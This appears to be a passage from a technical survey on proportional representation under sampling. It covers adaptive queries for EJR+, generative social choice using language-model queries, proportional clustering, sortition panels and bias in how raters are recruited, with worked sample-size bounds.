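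A committee can fail the test and still satisfy both axioms, so a failed test doesn't prove that a group has been neglected. Suppose there are three seats, 25% of the population approves an unelected candidate but no committee member, and another 30% approves that candidate and exactly one member. The committee meets both EJR+ conditions for this candidate, because 25% is less than one quota and the combined 55% is less than two. But the marginal gain from the candidate is 0.25 + 0.30/2 = 0.40, which is above 1/3, so the committee fails the test.

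Passing it also guarantees a minimum average number of approved committee members across a group, whereas EJR guarantees ℓ approved members to only one person in the group. Suppose a group with share s of the population all approve some candidate outside the committee, and they approve a committee members on average. The average of 1/(j + 1) across the group is at least 1/(a + 1), so the candidate's marginal gain is at least s/(a + 1). If the marginal gain is below 1/k, then a is greater than sk − 1. With ten seats, if 40% of the population agree on some unelected candidate, they approve more than three committee members on average. No rule can guarantee a better average than this in every election.

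The algorithm can stop once the largest marginal gain is below 1/(αk), with α less than 1. This weakens the guarantee, because only groups of at least ℓ/α quotas can then claim ℓ members. Each swap gains more, and for a fixed α the number of exact queries falls to order mk log k.

### Two billion voters for five seats

With real voters, the algorithm can only estimate marginal gains. Halpern and colleagues ask enough new voters about each list that the error in every estimate is at most a twelfth of the smallest gain a swap could have. For exact EJR with five seats, that smallest gain is 1/25, so the permitted error is 1/300. Guaranteeing this accuracy with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound takes about 2.9 million voters per list when m = 100 and δ = 0.05.

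The required accuracy adds a factor of k⁴ log m, and the total becomes order mk⁶ log k log m. The explicit bound from the proof is

578 · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) · ⌈(m − k)/(t − k)⌉ · B³ · ln(8mk⁴/δ), where B = αk²/((1 − α)k + 1)

and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With lists of 20, this gives 2.33 billion voters for α = 1 and 6.8 million for α = 0.5. The theorem as printed has 4 in place of 8 inside the logarithm, which gives 2.23 billion and 6.5 million, but the proof supports only the larger figures.

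The guarantee that needs fewer queries is weak. With α = 0.5 and five seats, a group needs 40% of the population to be guaranteed one member and 80% to be guaranteed two.

The method accounts for most of the 2.33 billion, and the short lists for only a small part. The greedy rules that Kehne analyses for full ballots also work on lists that contain the current committee. For each candidate outside the committee, greedy coverage uses only the number of supporters who approve no member, which can be counted from any such list that includes the candidate. Filling five seats takes 29 lists, each with the same 16,600 voters as before, so about 480,000 voters are enough for JR, compared with 83,000 with full ballots. The total number of individual answers rises only from 8.3 million to 9.6 million.

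The greedy justified candidate rule, which Brill and Peters introduced together with EJR+, can be run in the same way. For five seats, it needs at most ten checks with six lists each. Its threshold is halfway between the two quotas, so estimates must be accurate to within 1/60. This requires about 17,800 voters per list, or around 1.1 million in total.

Fixed lists do surprisingly well at this size. If every voter sees 20 candidates at random, one voter in 4,856 sees all five members of any given committee. PAV needs about 205,000 ballots per committee, so roughly a billion voters would be enough. The bound for full ballots applies unchanged because PAV scores a committee using only voters' opinions of that committee.

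| Method, with 20 answers per voter | Guarantee | Voters for k = 5, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive swaps | EJR+ | 2.33 billion |
| Adaptive swaps, α = 0.5 | relaxed EJR+ | 6.8 million |
| Random lists followed by PAV | EJR+ | about 1 billion |
| Greedy justified candidate rule on lists | EJR+ | 1.1 million |
| Greedy coverage on lists | JR | 480,000 |

The advantage of adapting appears as the number of candidates grows. With 200 candidates, the bound for random lists rises to about 39 billion voters, while the bound for adaptive swaps only doubles, to 4.5 billion. These are all worst-case upper bounds, but even the smallest is hundreds of times larger than most online consultations.

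### What happened with a few hundred voters

Halpern and colleagues ran the algorithm on data from Polis to see how it performs at realistic sizes. They report 13 datasets, but their appendix lists sizes for only 12, which range from 87 to 1,000 voters and from 31 to 1,719 comments. Each voter answered about 20 comments. The researchers chose committees of five, seven and ten for each dataset, which makes 39 problems, and repeated each one ten times.

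The version described above often failed the test with so few voters. It shows voters hopeless candidates as often as promising ones, and discards earlier answers after every swap. A second version keeps earlier answers. If a voter has seen an outsider but only three of the five current members, the answers still limit that voter's contribution to the outsider's marginal gain. Treating the two unseen members as disapproved gives an upper limit, and treating them as approved gives a lower one. This version also shows voters promising candidates more often and makes a swap as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

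Reusing answers complicates the statistics, because earlier votes now influence which lists come next. Halpern and colleagues handle this with Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each step to depend on the past. The resulting guarantee is worse. It requires on the order of mk⁷ log k log m voters, or about 16 billion in the five-seat example. In practice, the second version did much better than this guarantee. It passed the test for exact EJR in 83% of cases, and in all cases it protected every group of at least 4/3 quotas. Approval voting failed in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

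These runs did not meet the theorem's conditions. Halpern and colleagues used six voters per list, a number they had chosen using artificial data, instead of the millions the theorem requires. They also removed comments that more than 60% of participants approved, because such comments make EJR trivial to satisfy. Removing them made the trial harder and more informative.

Other features of the experiment may have made the task easier. Matrix factorisation had supplied the missing votes, so the 83% was measured on ballots that were largely inferred. The technique assumes that a few underlying dimensions explain most opinions, and real people may be less regular. The committee was also judged against only the people who answered. The experiment therefore tests whether an algorithm can handle unanswered questions, but not how well the result carries over to people who never took part.

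In the Reddit experiment, 608 voters answered 20 questions each, and the algorithm had to choose ten of 2,135 comments. Half of each voter's questions were about the current committee, which left fewer than three votes per comment for the rest. The algorithm still came close to passing the test, which limits the largest marginal gain to 0.1. Approval voting, using every voter's full votes, chose a committee whose largest marginal gain was 0.147.

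A platform that uses such an algorithm has to let it choose at least some of what participants see. The platform also needs a deadline for new comments, because a comment that arrives late may not collect enough votes for the guarantee to cover it.

### Coverage with partial ballots

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) uses similar lists to maximise coverage. The goal is to get close to 63% of the best possible coverage, the limit for polynomial-time methods mentioned earlier. With fixed questions, this takes at least on the order of m² answers. On Polis the number of comments tends to be proportional to the number of participants, so fixed questions save nothing over asking every participant about every comment. The paper's adaptive greedy rule needs only on the order of m log m answers.

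For 1,000 candidates, eight seats and lists of 20, they calculate that 432,920 answers are enough to secure 85% of that 63%. This figure is too low in general, because the proof expresses the sampling error as a share of voters but compares it with coverage counted in people. For example, if only eight people in a hundred million approve anything, a sample of this size will almost certainly miss all of them. If both quantities are expressed as shares and the best committee covers 80% of the population, each pick must come within 1.5 percentage points of the best available, and the same procedure needs about 56 million voters. The number still grows in line with m log m as long as the best committee covers a reasonable share of the population.

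Their experiments do not depend on this calculation. On 18 Polis datasets, with missing votes again filled in artificially, and on 100 synthetic datasets, the algorithms reached 85 to 95% of their full-ballot coverage with only one list of 20 per voter. With five lists per voter, a local search that also allows quotas for categories of candidates reached about 95%. Under the theoretical bound for that search, every participant in the Taiwanese Uber discussion would have to answer some 700 million lists.

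High coverage is useful for a summary meant to show as many participants as possible something they agree with, but it doesn't establish JR. For eight seats, the swap argument works only if coverage is within 1/64 (about 1.6 percentage points) of the best. If full ballots give 80% coverage, losing a twentieth of that lowers coverage by four points, which is too much for the argument to apply.

### When preferences follow a pattern

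The hard examples depend on allowing any combination of approvals. If the organiser has good reason to expect a pattern in the approvals, much shorter lists may be enough.

Huang and colleagues consider a population with at most s types of voter, where voters of the same type have the same ballot. Distinguishing s types takes at least log₂ s yes-or-no answers, so eight types need lists of at least three candidates. With lists of s candidates, an efficient algorithm reconstructs the full approval profile using on the order of m log s queries. They conjecture that lists of two are enough for JR when there are no more types than seats. Their results have appeared as an extended abstract, without proofs.

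In another common pattern, the candidates can be arranged in a line, for example from left to right, so that each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. Lists of two then reveal much more than usual. Suppose a and b are on the committee, c lies between them, and no other member does. To check JR for c, we need the share of voters who approve c but neither a nor b. Anyone who approves both a and b must also approve c, so this share is

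share(c) − share(a and c) − share(b and c) + share(a and b)

and pairs are enough to calculate it. Without the line, the last term would be the share who approve all three, which pairs can't reveal.

If the ordering of the candidates is known, Huang and colleagues achieve EJR+ with only on the order of m pairs. If it is unknown, on the order of m² fixed pairs are necessary and sufficient, although their method for finding the ordering is computationally slow. The two-seat example above shows why the ordering matters. Its approvals fit on a line, with candidates 2 and 3 side by side and 1 apart from them, but an organiser who doesn't know the line has to search for the right pair.

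Pairs help less when all that is known is that voters approve few candidates. If no voter approves more than q candidates, on the order of m² pairs are enough to guarantee relaxed JR with α = 2/q. For q = 2 this is full JR, since one pair can contain a voter's entire ballot. For q = 10, a group must contain at least five quotas of voters before the guarantee covers it, and with five seats that is the whole population.

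Springham and colleagues also place candidates on a line, but add a probability model and a second kind of question. The line has σ separate segments, which might correspond to political parties, and each voter approves candidates in only one of them. The two ends of the stretch a voter approves are drawn at random from a distribution the organiser already knows. Besides asking about single candidates, the organiser may ask whether all the candidates a voter approves lie between two given points.

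With these questions, the organiser can locate a voter's approvals by repeated halving. The organiser first finds the segment, then tries points on an increasingly fine grid until the voter approves a candidate, and then searches outwards for both ends of the stretch. In the proof sketch by Springham and colleagues, each finer grid halves the chance that the voter has still not approved anything. Learning a complete ballot over all m candidates therefore takes on the order of log m questions on average.

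Satisfying PJR+, a proportionality axiom weaker than EJR+, takes even fewer questions. The average is on the order of log(σk) per voter, regardless of the number of candidates. If ℓ quotas of voters all approve the same unelected candidate, PJR+ requires that they approve at least ℓ committee members between them, whereas EJR+ requires that at least one of them approve at least ℓ members. The committee is certain to satisfy PJR+, and chance affects only the number of questions.

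That certainty comes from questioning every voter, so the total number of questions grows with the population, whereas the bounds for sampled voters do not depend on population size. The certainty also requires approvals to form unbroken stretches. If a voter approves candidates at both ends of a segment but none in the middle, the search may find the approved candidates at one end and record those at the other as disapproved.

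## Sampling when the options are unlimited or preferences are distances

The sample sizes for full ballots all grow with log m, which becomes a problem when the candidates are all the texts that someone could write. English has fewer than a million words, so there are up to 10⁶⁰⁰ statements of 100 words. Choosing five of them by coverage requires a sample of about 8.6 million voters, compared with 27,300 when there are a hundred comments to choose from. If the texts can be any length, m is infinite and the formula gives no finite sample size. The same problem arises when the candidates are points on a map or divisions of a budget.

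The logarithm comes from the union bound, which sets aside a separate risk of error for every candidate. This is wasteful when candidates are alike. Two statements that differ by one comma have nearly the same supporters, so an accurate estimate for one is accurate for the other. The bound can instead depend on how many different groups of supporters the candidates can have.

### Counting groups instead of candidates

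Suppose everyone's opinion is a point on a line from left to right, and the supporters of each statement fill an unbroken stretch of that line. With two people, every combination of supporters is possible: both, neither, only the left one or only the right one. With three people, the outer two can't be the only supporters, because the person between them would also support the statement. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of people for which every combination is possible, so here it is 2.

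If the VC dimension d is finite, even infinitely many statements produce at most on the order of n^d different groups of supporters among n people. Among 1,000 people on the line, for example, there are at most 500,501 such groups, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable ones. The union bound can therefore sum over groups instead of candidates, which replaces log m with roughly d log n. Because the groups depend on who is in the sample, the proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary one, which changes the bound only by constant factors.

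A committee satisfies JR if, for each candidate outside it, the share of people who approve that candidate but no committee member is below 1/k. The greedy coverage rule, run on a sample, picks a committee for which each such share is at most 1/(k+1) in the sample. If, for every committee and outside candidate, the sample share differs from the true share by less than the quota gap, 1/k − 1/(k+1), then the chosen committee satisfies JR for the population. The group behind each share depends on k + 1 candidates, so there are at most on the order of n^(d(k+1)) such groups. With a permitted error of order 1/k², the sample size is of order k⁵d, up to logarithmic factors, instead of k⁵ log m.

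The size of d depends on people's preferences. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people like a statement less the further it is from their own position, the VC dimension is 4. If nothing is known about preferences, the limit for statements of w words is about 20w, or 2,000 for 100 words, which is no better than using log m directly. Fish and colleagues expect real opinions to be much closer to the first case, because a very high VC dimension would require, for example, statements that appeal to both ends of a spectrum but not to the middle. The argument is plausible but rests on intuition rather than data.

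### One fitting statement for each person

Fish and colleagues want to summarise participants' free-text opinions in k statements, which may be newly written. Each participant has a utility for every possible statement, which measures how well it captures their view. Each statement is supposed to express a complete viewpoint, so a participant needs one that fits closely. If several partly fitting statements could substitute for one close fit, the summary would tend to consist of vague statements that offend nobody.

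A committee of k statements satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if the n participants can each be assigned to one of its statements, with n/k participants per statement up to rounding, so that no group can object. A group can object if it has at least n/k members and there is a possible statement and a utility level such that every member's utility is at least that level for the possible statement but below it for their assigned statement.

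On approval ballots, where utility is 0 or 1, BJR implies JR and is sometimes stricter. In the original example of 300 voters, the committee {A, D, E} satisfies JR. But a balanced assignment can assign only 100 voters to A, so at least 100 of A's 200 supporters are assigned to D or E, which they don't approve. These voters all approve B and make up a full quota, so the committee fails BJR. The committee {A, B, D} satisfies BJR.

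The shared level of utility matters because some elections would have no acceptable committee if a group could object whenever each member preferred the new statement to their assigned one.

### Two kinds of question for a language model

No process can list all possible statements, so Fish and colleagues rely on two kinds of query. A discriminative query returns how much a given person likes a given statement. A generative query takes a group and a number r, and returns a new statement chosen so that the r-th most satisfied member of the group likes it as much as possible. The larger r is, the more people the statement has to suit, from one person when r is 1 to the whole group when r is the group's size. The proofs assume perfect answers, but in practice a language model answers both kinds of query from what participants have written, and it makes mistakes.

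The greedy process fills one seat at a time.

1. Use a generative query on all remaining participants, with r = n/k.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k remaining participants who like the new statement most. Assign them to it and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are k statements.

To see why the result satisfies BJR, suppose a group of n/k participants could object because they all like some statement s at level θ or above but like their assigned statements at levels below θ. At the start of the first round that sets aside a member of this group, the whole group is still present, so at least n/k of the remaining participants like s at level θ or above. The query returns a statement that does at least as well, and the process assigns it to the n/k participants who like it most, so they all like it at level θ or above. They include a member of the group, which contradicts the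 objection.

The process needs only k generative queries. For 100 participants and five statements, it also needs at most 300 discriminative queries: 100 in the first round, then 80, 60, 40 and 20.

### Why some prompts must grow with the population

The first generative query concerns all participants at once, so its prompt must describe each of them. Each description can take hundreds of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. At 500 tokens each, descriptions of 100,000 participants take 50 million tokens. Fish and colleagues therefore ask whether queries about smaller groups are enough.

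If each generative query can include at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, no process can guarantee even JR, however many queries it makes. Suppose everyone approves one popular statement, but every group of up to this size also has a niche statement that only its members approve. For any group in a query, its niche statement is as good as the popular one, so the model may return niche statements every time. With 300 participants and three seats, a group can have at most 66 members, so three niche statements satisfy at most 198 people. That leaves at least 102 people, more than the quota of 100, who all approve the popular statement but none of the three selected.

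Groups of n/k people are large enough in principle, because the process can try every possible group. But for 100 participants and five statements, the first round alone would involve about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. Fish and colleagues prove that preferences without structure can make such numbers unavoidable. If queries include at most n/8 people, a process needs at least

(2/k) · e^(n/(12k))

generative queries to guarantee JR. For ten statements, this is about 830 queries with 1,000 participants and 3 × 10³⁵ with 10,000. A process that has to finish in reasonable time therefore needs some queries about more than an eighth of all participants, and this number grows with the population.

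### Using a random sample in each query

The examples behind these results give every group its own niche statement, so the VC dimension grows with the population. If the VC dimension has a fixed limit, the process can put a random sample of participants in each generative query instead.

With five statements, a quota is 20% of the participants. In each round, the process draws a fresh sample from all participants and removes anyone already assigned a statement. It then obtains a statement intended to satisfy 19% of the original sample as well as possible. Finally, it assigns this statement to the remaining participants who like it most, up to 18% of all participants.

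These two steps of one percentage point allow for sampling error. If the sample is large enough, a group with 20% of the participants makes up at least 19% of the sample. A statement that satisfies 19% of the sample at some level also satisfies at least 18% of all participants at that level, so the earlier proof still works. After five rounds, the remaining 10% of participants are too few to make up a quota, and they can fill the free places in the assignment.

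For general k, each step is 1/(4k²), and the sample size is of order

k⁴ · (d + log(k/δ))

The process then satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires only an upper bound on d, not knowledge of the preference structure.

The required sample is large, though its size doesn't depend on the number of participants. The theorem leaves out the constant factor, so it gives no exact number. For comparison, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 people to estimate the support for just one fixed statement to within one percentage point with 95% probability. At 500 tokens per person, that is about nine million tokens. Fish and colleagues' trial on abortion policy had 100 participants and used the process without sampling.

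Sampling also shortens only the generative queries. The discriminative queries still cover all participants, and Kehne notes that this approach assumes a text from every voter. The BJR guarantee therefore applies to the participants. Extending it to a larger population they were drawn from requires a separate argument, like the one for JR above.

### When everyone wants the nearest option

Suppose a city of n people is building k parks and everyone will use the nearest one. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, call a choice of sites proportional if no group of at least n/k people would all be closer to the same unused site than to their nearest park.

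Minimising the total distance can violate this. For example, a region might have three districts with equal populations: a sprawling suburb and, far away from it, two compact neighbourhoods close to each other. With three parks to place, minimising the total distance puts two in the suburb and leaves the neighbourhoods to share one, even though each neighbourhood makes up a full quota and could have its own park.

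Members of a group can object here even if they have no common level of satisfaction, so a proportional choice doesn't always exist. Chen and colleagues give an example with two identical areas far apart, each with three people and three possible park sites. In each area, the first person is 4, 1 and 2 km from the three sites, the second is 2, 4 and 1 km away, and the third is 1, 2 and 4 km away. Only three parks can be built in total, so one area gets at most one. The quota is two people. If that area's park is at the first site, the first two people could both halve their distance by moving it to the third site. The other two sites lead to the same kind of objection.

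The usual relaxation counts an objection only if every member of the group would get closer by more than a factor ρ. In this example, ρ has to be at least 2. The Greedy Capture algorithm always achieves ρ = 1 + √2, about 2.41. It grows a circle around every site at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k unserved people, the city builds a park at that site and counts them as served. The circles around finished parks keep growing and serve anyone else they reach. This resembles the greedy process for BJR, with closeness as the utility.

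The factor comes from comparing two members of an objecting group. Suppose the group wants a park at y, and its furthest member lives at distance r from y. Some member must live within r of a finished park x, because otherwise the circle around y would have captured the whole group. If this member lives at distance a from y, their distance to x is at most r/a times their distance to y. The furthest member lives at most r + a + r from x, which is 2 + a/r times their distance to y. Whatever a is, the smaller of these two ratios is at most 1 + √2.

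Chen and colleagues also show what happens if the city surveys only a random sample. For each choice of k sites and each alternative site, the sample gives an estimate of the share of people who would get closer by more than ρ. If all these estimates are accurate to within ε, a choice that is ρ-proportional for the sample is also ρ-proportional for the population, as long as the quota is raised from 1/k to 1/k + ε. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this takes on the order of

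(k/ε²) · log(m/δ)

people. Chen and colleagues write k³/ε² because they measure ε as a fraction of the quota. For five parks, 100 possible sites and ε = δ = 0.05, the calculation gives about 5,300 people, and the guarantee covers groups of at least 25%.

The city can also keep the ordinary quota of 20% by running Greedy Capture on the sample with a threshold just above 1/(k+1). It still builds at most k parks, and the factor remains 1 + √2. The permitted error is the quota gap, 1/30, so a sample of about 11,900 people is enough. The same calculation works for JR on approval ballots. With five seats and 100 candidates, the greedy coverage rule needs a sample of about 11,900 voters, rather than the 27,300 for choosing the highest coverage.

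These numbers still depend on log m. If parks can be anywhere on a map, the VC dimension can replace log m. The people who live closer to y than to x are all on one side of a straight line, and half-planes have VC dimension 3. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) report in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* that Evi Micha and Nisarg Shah proved a bound for straight-line distances, and that the question is open for distances in general.

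Proportionality in this sense is also a weak guarantee for large groups, because it depends only on each person's distance to the nearest centre. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) gives the example of placing one centre at point 0 and ten at point 1. If everyone lives at one of these two points, everyone already has a centre where they live, so the placement satisfies proportionality even if most people live at 0.

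### Budgets decided by a random panel

An outcome is in the core if no group could use its proportional share of the seats or money to get something that all its members prefer. For parks, this is equivalent to the condition Chen and colleagues use. A group of two quotas could claim two parks, but one of those parks would be the nearest for at least a full quota of its members, who could already object on their own.

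Brustle and colleagues apply the core to a budget that can be divided in any way among m projects. A panel drawn at random from the population chooses the allocation, as in a citizens' assembly. Each person's dissatisfaction with an allocation is a number between 0 and 1. More money for a project never raises anyone's dissatisfaction, and a small change in the allocation changes it only slightly.

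Because costs change gradually, it is enough to check a grid of allocations that has a point close to every possible allocation. The grid has on the order of (1/ε)^m points, so the union bound contributes m log(1/ε). The number of projects enters directly, instead of through its logarithm, because each project adds a dimension to the grid. The required panel size is of order

(1/ε²) · (m log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

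If a panel of this size chooses an allocation that is approximately in the core for its own members, the allocation is also approximately in the core for the population with probability at least 1 − δ. The approximation allows slack in the share of the budget a group can claim, and in the absolute and relative gains its members need before their objection counts. Going from the panel to the population adds ε to the slack in the budget share and in the absolute gain, but doesn't change the slack in the relative gain.

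For ten projects and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 13,000 people, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had about 100. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about an assembly of that size, though one could still choose fairly, because the bound covers the worst case. For the simpler goal of keeping the average cost within ε of the lowest possible, Brustle and colleagues prove that a panel of order m/ε² is necessary, so better methods can't reduce the number by much.

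The theorem also treats each person's costs as fixed, although members of an assembly often change their minds. Brustle and colleagues follow the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that an assembly's decision should approximate what the whole population would decide if it deliberated. On this view, the theorem's costs are those the population would have after deliberating, which nobody can observe.

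For some goals, the number of options hardly affects how large a panel we need. Brustle and colleagues measure how well a panel represents the population by the Wasserstein distance. For people spread along a road of length 1, this is the average distance we would have to move the panel's members to make their positions match the population's. Moving them by ε on average changes the average distance to the nearest bus stop by at most ε, wherever the stops are. A panel of order 1/ε² people is therefore enough to place any number of stops with nearly the lowest average distance. But this guarantee covers only the average, and the example of the suburb and the two neighbourhoods shows that placing stops to minimise the average distance can neglect a full quota of people.

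### Is the panel itself proportional?

A panel can also be the committee, with the population as both voters and candidates. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2025) studies whether such a panel represents every group in proportion to its size. It assumes a distance between any two people, based on traits such as age, gender and education, and measures how poorly a panel represents a person by the distance to its q-th closest member. With q = 2 and distance based on age alone, a 40-year-old is better represented by a panel aged 20, 40, 40 and 60 than by one aged 30, 30, 50 and 50, although the average age difference is ten years in both.

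The simplest method draws k people uniformly at random, which gives everyone the same chance of a seat. But a group that makes up 10% of the population, and is therefore entitled to one of ten seats, is missing from about 35% of random panels of ten. If its members are very similar to each other and very different from everyone else, its absence can cause an arbitrarily large violation of the core. Ebadian and Micha prove that uniform selection can produce such panels for every q below k.

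Uniform selection does better on average. For any given alternative panel, some people might reduce their cost by more than a factor of 4 if it replaced the panel drawn. Averaged over all draws, there are too few of these people to be entitled to a panel of the alternative's size.

To protect against bad draws, Ebadian and Micha adapt Greedy Capture. Roughly, their algorithm divides the population into k equal-sized groups of similar people and draws one person from each group. Everyone still has the same chance of a seat, and every panel it can produce is within a factor of 6 of the core, for all values of q at once. No method that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a factor below 2.

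This protection requires knowing everyone's characteristics before the draw, whereas uniform selection requires only a list of names. In experiments with two demographic datasets, the two methods performed similarly for large q, but for small q uniform selection often had unbounded violations when the population formed close-knit groups. A panel that is proportional by age and education is proportional in its opinions only to the extent that age and education predict them.

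### Sampling issues as well as people

There can be too many issues to ask about, as well as too many people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this by sampling person–issue pairs. Each draw picks an issue, with a higher probability for more important ones, and records a random person's preference on it. A rule then uses the sample to choose a position on every issue, including those no one was asked about, and the combination of positions must belong to a given permitted set. Qiu treats language model training as an example, in which people judge a sample of model responses and the permitted combinations are the behaviours the model can learn.

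For yes-or-no issues, the utility of a combination is the probability that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample estimates this utility to within ε for all permitted combinations at once if the number of pairs is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the permitted combinations. Here V is the largest number of issues on which the permitted combinations include every pattern of yes and no. Suppose each permitted combination accepts all proposals below some cost limit and rejects the rest. Then V is 1 for any number of proposals, because no permitted combination accepts the more expensive of two proposals and rejects the cheaper one. If 1,000 issues can be decided independently, V is 1,000.

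A majority rule that chooses the permitted combination with the most agreement in the sample is then within 2ε of the highest possible utility. When issues have more than two outcomes and people rank them, Qiu proves a similar result for rules that score each combination by how well it matches the sampled rankings. With N outcomes per issue, the required number of pairs grows with the number of issues times N log N.

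Qiu also adapts the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem so that they must hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule doesn't reverse that order unless correcting it would change something else. Non-dictatorship means that no group with less than half of the population can always impose its view on an issue. Every rule in this model satisfies non-dictatorship because it treats people as interchangeable. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the collective order of two outcomes depends only on how people order those two. A new axiom, convergence, requires the rule to settle on an order for two outcomes unless the population is evenly split between them.

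No rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, independence and convergence together when each issue has three or more outcomes and all combinations are permitted. A second theorem extends this result to restricted sets of combinations when the permitted rankings on some issue have a certain cyclic structure.

None of these axioms requires proportionality, and the majority rule can decide every issue in favor of the same 51% of people. Person–issue pairs could not support a guarantee such as JR anyway, because they don't show which views belong to the same person, and neither do the separate totals for A and D in the first example.

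## When the raters are not a random sample of the population

The sample sizes so far assume that raters are drawn at random from the population. But most raters are volunteers or crowdworkers, and some people are more likely to sign up than others. We can still treat these raters as random draws from a pool in which each person is weighted by their chance of becoming a rater. The earlier bounds then hold for this pool, but only part of the guarantee extends to the population.

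### From the pool to the population

The total variation distance, τ, measures how far the distribution of ballots in the pool is from the distribution in the population. It is the largest gap, over all sets of ballots, between the share of the pool and the share of the population whose ballots are in the set. If τ is 0.03, a pattern such as "approves D but neither A nor B" can be at most three percentage points more or less common in the pool than in the population.

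Kehne defines JR and EJR+ with an adjustable quota q. A committee satisfies JR at quota q for the pool if, for every candidate not on the committee, the share of the pool that approves that candidate and no committee member is below q. The corresponding share of the population is at most τ larger, so it is below q + τ, and the committee satisfies JR at quota q + τ for the population.

EJR+ requires that, for every ℓ from 1 to k, the share of the pool that approves any given candidate outside the committee and fewer than ℓ committee members is below ℓq. The corresponding share of the population is below ℓq + τ, which is at most ℓ(q + τ), so EJR+ also holds there at quota q + τ. The guarantee for larger groups weakens by less than this quota suggests, because τ is added only once rather than ℓ times.

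This argument does not depend on the number of raters. Asking more people from the same pool brings the estimates closer to the pool's shares, which may differ from the population's.

The organiser can still guarantee JR at the ordinary quota of 1/k if τ is smaller than the quota gap. The committee then has to satisfy JR for the pool at quota 1/k − τ, which leaves the gap minus τ for sampling error. With five seats the gap is 3.3 percentage points. If τ is half of that, the greedy coverage rule needs about 47,500 raters for 100 candidates, compared with 11,900 when τ is zero. With ten seats the gap is 0.91 points, so if τ is one point, no number of raters is enough to guarantee JR.

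### A bloc that stays away

Suppose there are ten seats and a tenth of the population approves only candidate D. None of these people become raters. Everyone else approves the same ten other candidates, and a rule elects those ten. Every rater approves the entire committee, so it satisfies EJR+ for the rater pool. But it fails JR for the population, because D's supporters make up a full quota and approve no committee member.

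Here τ is ten percentage points, and the transfer result is exact, because JR holds for the population at every quota above 10% and fails at 10%. A better rule wouldn't help, because the ballots would be the same if D had no supporters anywhere. If hundreds of candidates have no support in the pool, the ballots don't show which of them the absent people want.

A bloc can also lose its seat without being completely absent. Suppose it makes up exactly 1/k of the population and its members are r times as likely to join the pool as other people. Its share of the pool is then

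r / (r + k − 1)

which is no more than the Droop quota, 1/(k+1), when r is 1 − 1/k or less. With ten seats, no rule can promise the bloc a seat if its members are at most 90% as likely to join as everyone else. With five seats, the limit is 80%.

Kehne suggests reading election turnout in the same way. If each voter decides independently whether to take part, each with their own probability, the votes cast resemble a random sample from a population weighted by those probabilities. The sample-size bounds then give the turnout a voting rule needs, but the guarantee applies to the weighted population. If a tenth of the electorate turns out at 40% and the rest at 60%, that tenth casts 6.9% of the votes, well below the Droop quota for ten seats. The guarantee also doesn't cover an organised boycott, because the voters' decisions are then not independent.

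### Reweighting by known traits

Citizens' assemblies face this problem. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2 to 5% of invited people are willing to serve. Invitations to Climate Assembly UK, a 110-person panel that met in 2020, reached about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 volunteered.

Their remedy requires knowing each person's probability of volunteering, qᵢ. The organiser then selects from the volunteers with probabilities proportional to 1/qᵢ. Someone with a 1% chance of volunteering is four times as likely to be picked from the volunteers as someone with a 4% chance, so both have the same overall chance of being selected. The equivalent for ballots is to weight each one by 1/qᵢ.

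Organisers usually impose quotas on traits such as age and gender instead. Quotas apply to each trait separately, so a panel can have the right number of women and of young people but too few young women. In a simulation with a synthetic British population, the selection method then in use gave some people less than half the chance of a seat that they would have had if everyone's chances were equal. The weighted method gave everyone a nearly equal chance, though the simulation assumed that the estimated probabilities of joining were correct.

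Estimating those probabilities is difficult because organisers know nothing about people who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers with 1,915 respondents to a general social survey. They assumed that a person's probability of joining is a baseline multiplied by one factor for each trait. They estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to join. The lowest estimated probability among the volunteers was 0.78%, compared with an average of 2.9%.

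Weighting has a cost in raters. A few heavily weighted ballots can dominate an estimate, so n weighted ballots are only as informative as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

equally weighted ones. If the weights make the pool's traits match the population's exactly, this number replaces n in Hoeffding's inequality. For example, if half the population supplies only a tenth of the raters, each of those raters gets a weight of 5 and each of the others 5/9. The 738 voters that estimate one candidate's support to within five points become 2,050. In general, if no weight is more than w times the average, the required number grows by at most a factor of w. For the UK estimates, w is about 3.7.

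Weighting is unreliable when very few members of a group volunteer. Only four of the 1,715 UK volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, although that group's proportional share was 6.5 of the 110 seats, or 5.9%. Flanigan and colleagues left this trait out of their main analysis and note that a proportional panel would have required far more invitations. To restore the group's share, each of the four ballots would have to count as much as 25 average ones, which would reduce the effective sample size from 1,715 to about 720. The group's views would still come from only four people, who may not be typical of it because they volunteered for a climate assembly.

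Without the weights, τ could be large. If exactly this group supported some candidate, that candidate would have 0.2% support in the pool and 5.9% in the population. That difference alone is about six times the quota gap for ten seats.

Weighting assumes that people who join have the same mix of ballots as people with the same recorded traits who don't. It doesn't correct for differences within these trait groups. Suppose that in every combination of age, gender and education, a tenth of people distrust AI companies too much to rate anything for them. The remaining people match the census perfectly on these traits, so every demographic weight is 1. If the missing tenth agrees on a candidate that nobody else approves, the weighted sample contains no approvals for that candidate, as in the earlier case of a bloc that stays away.

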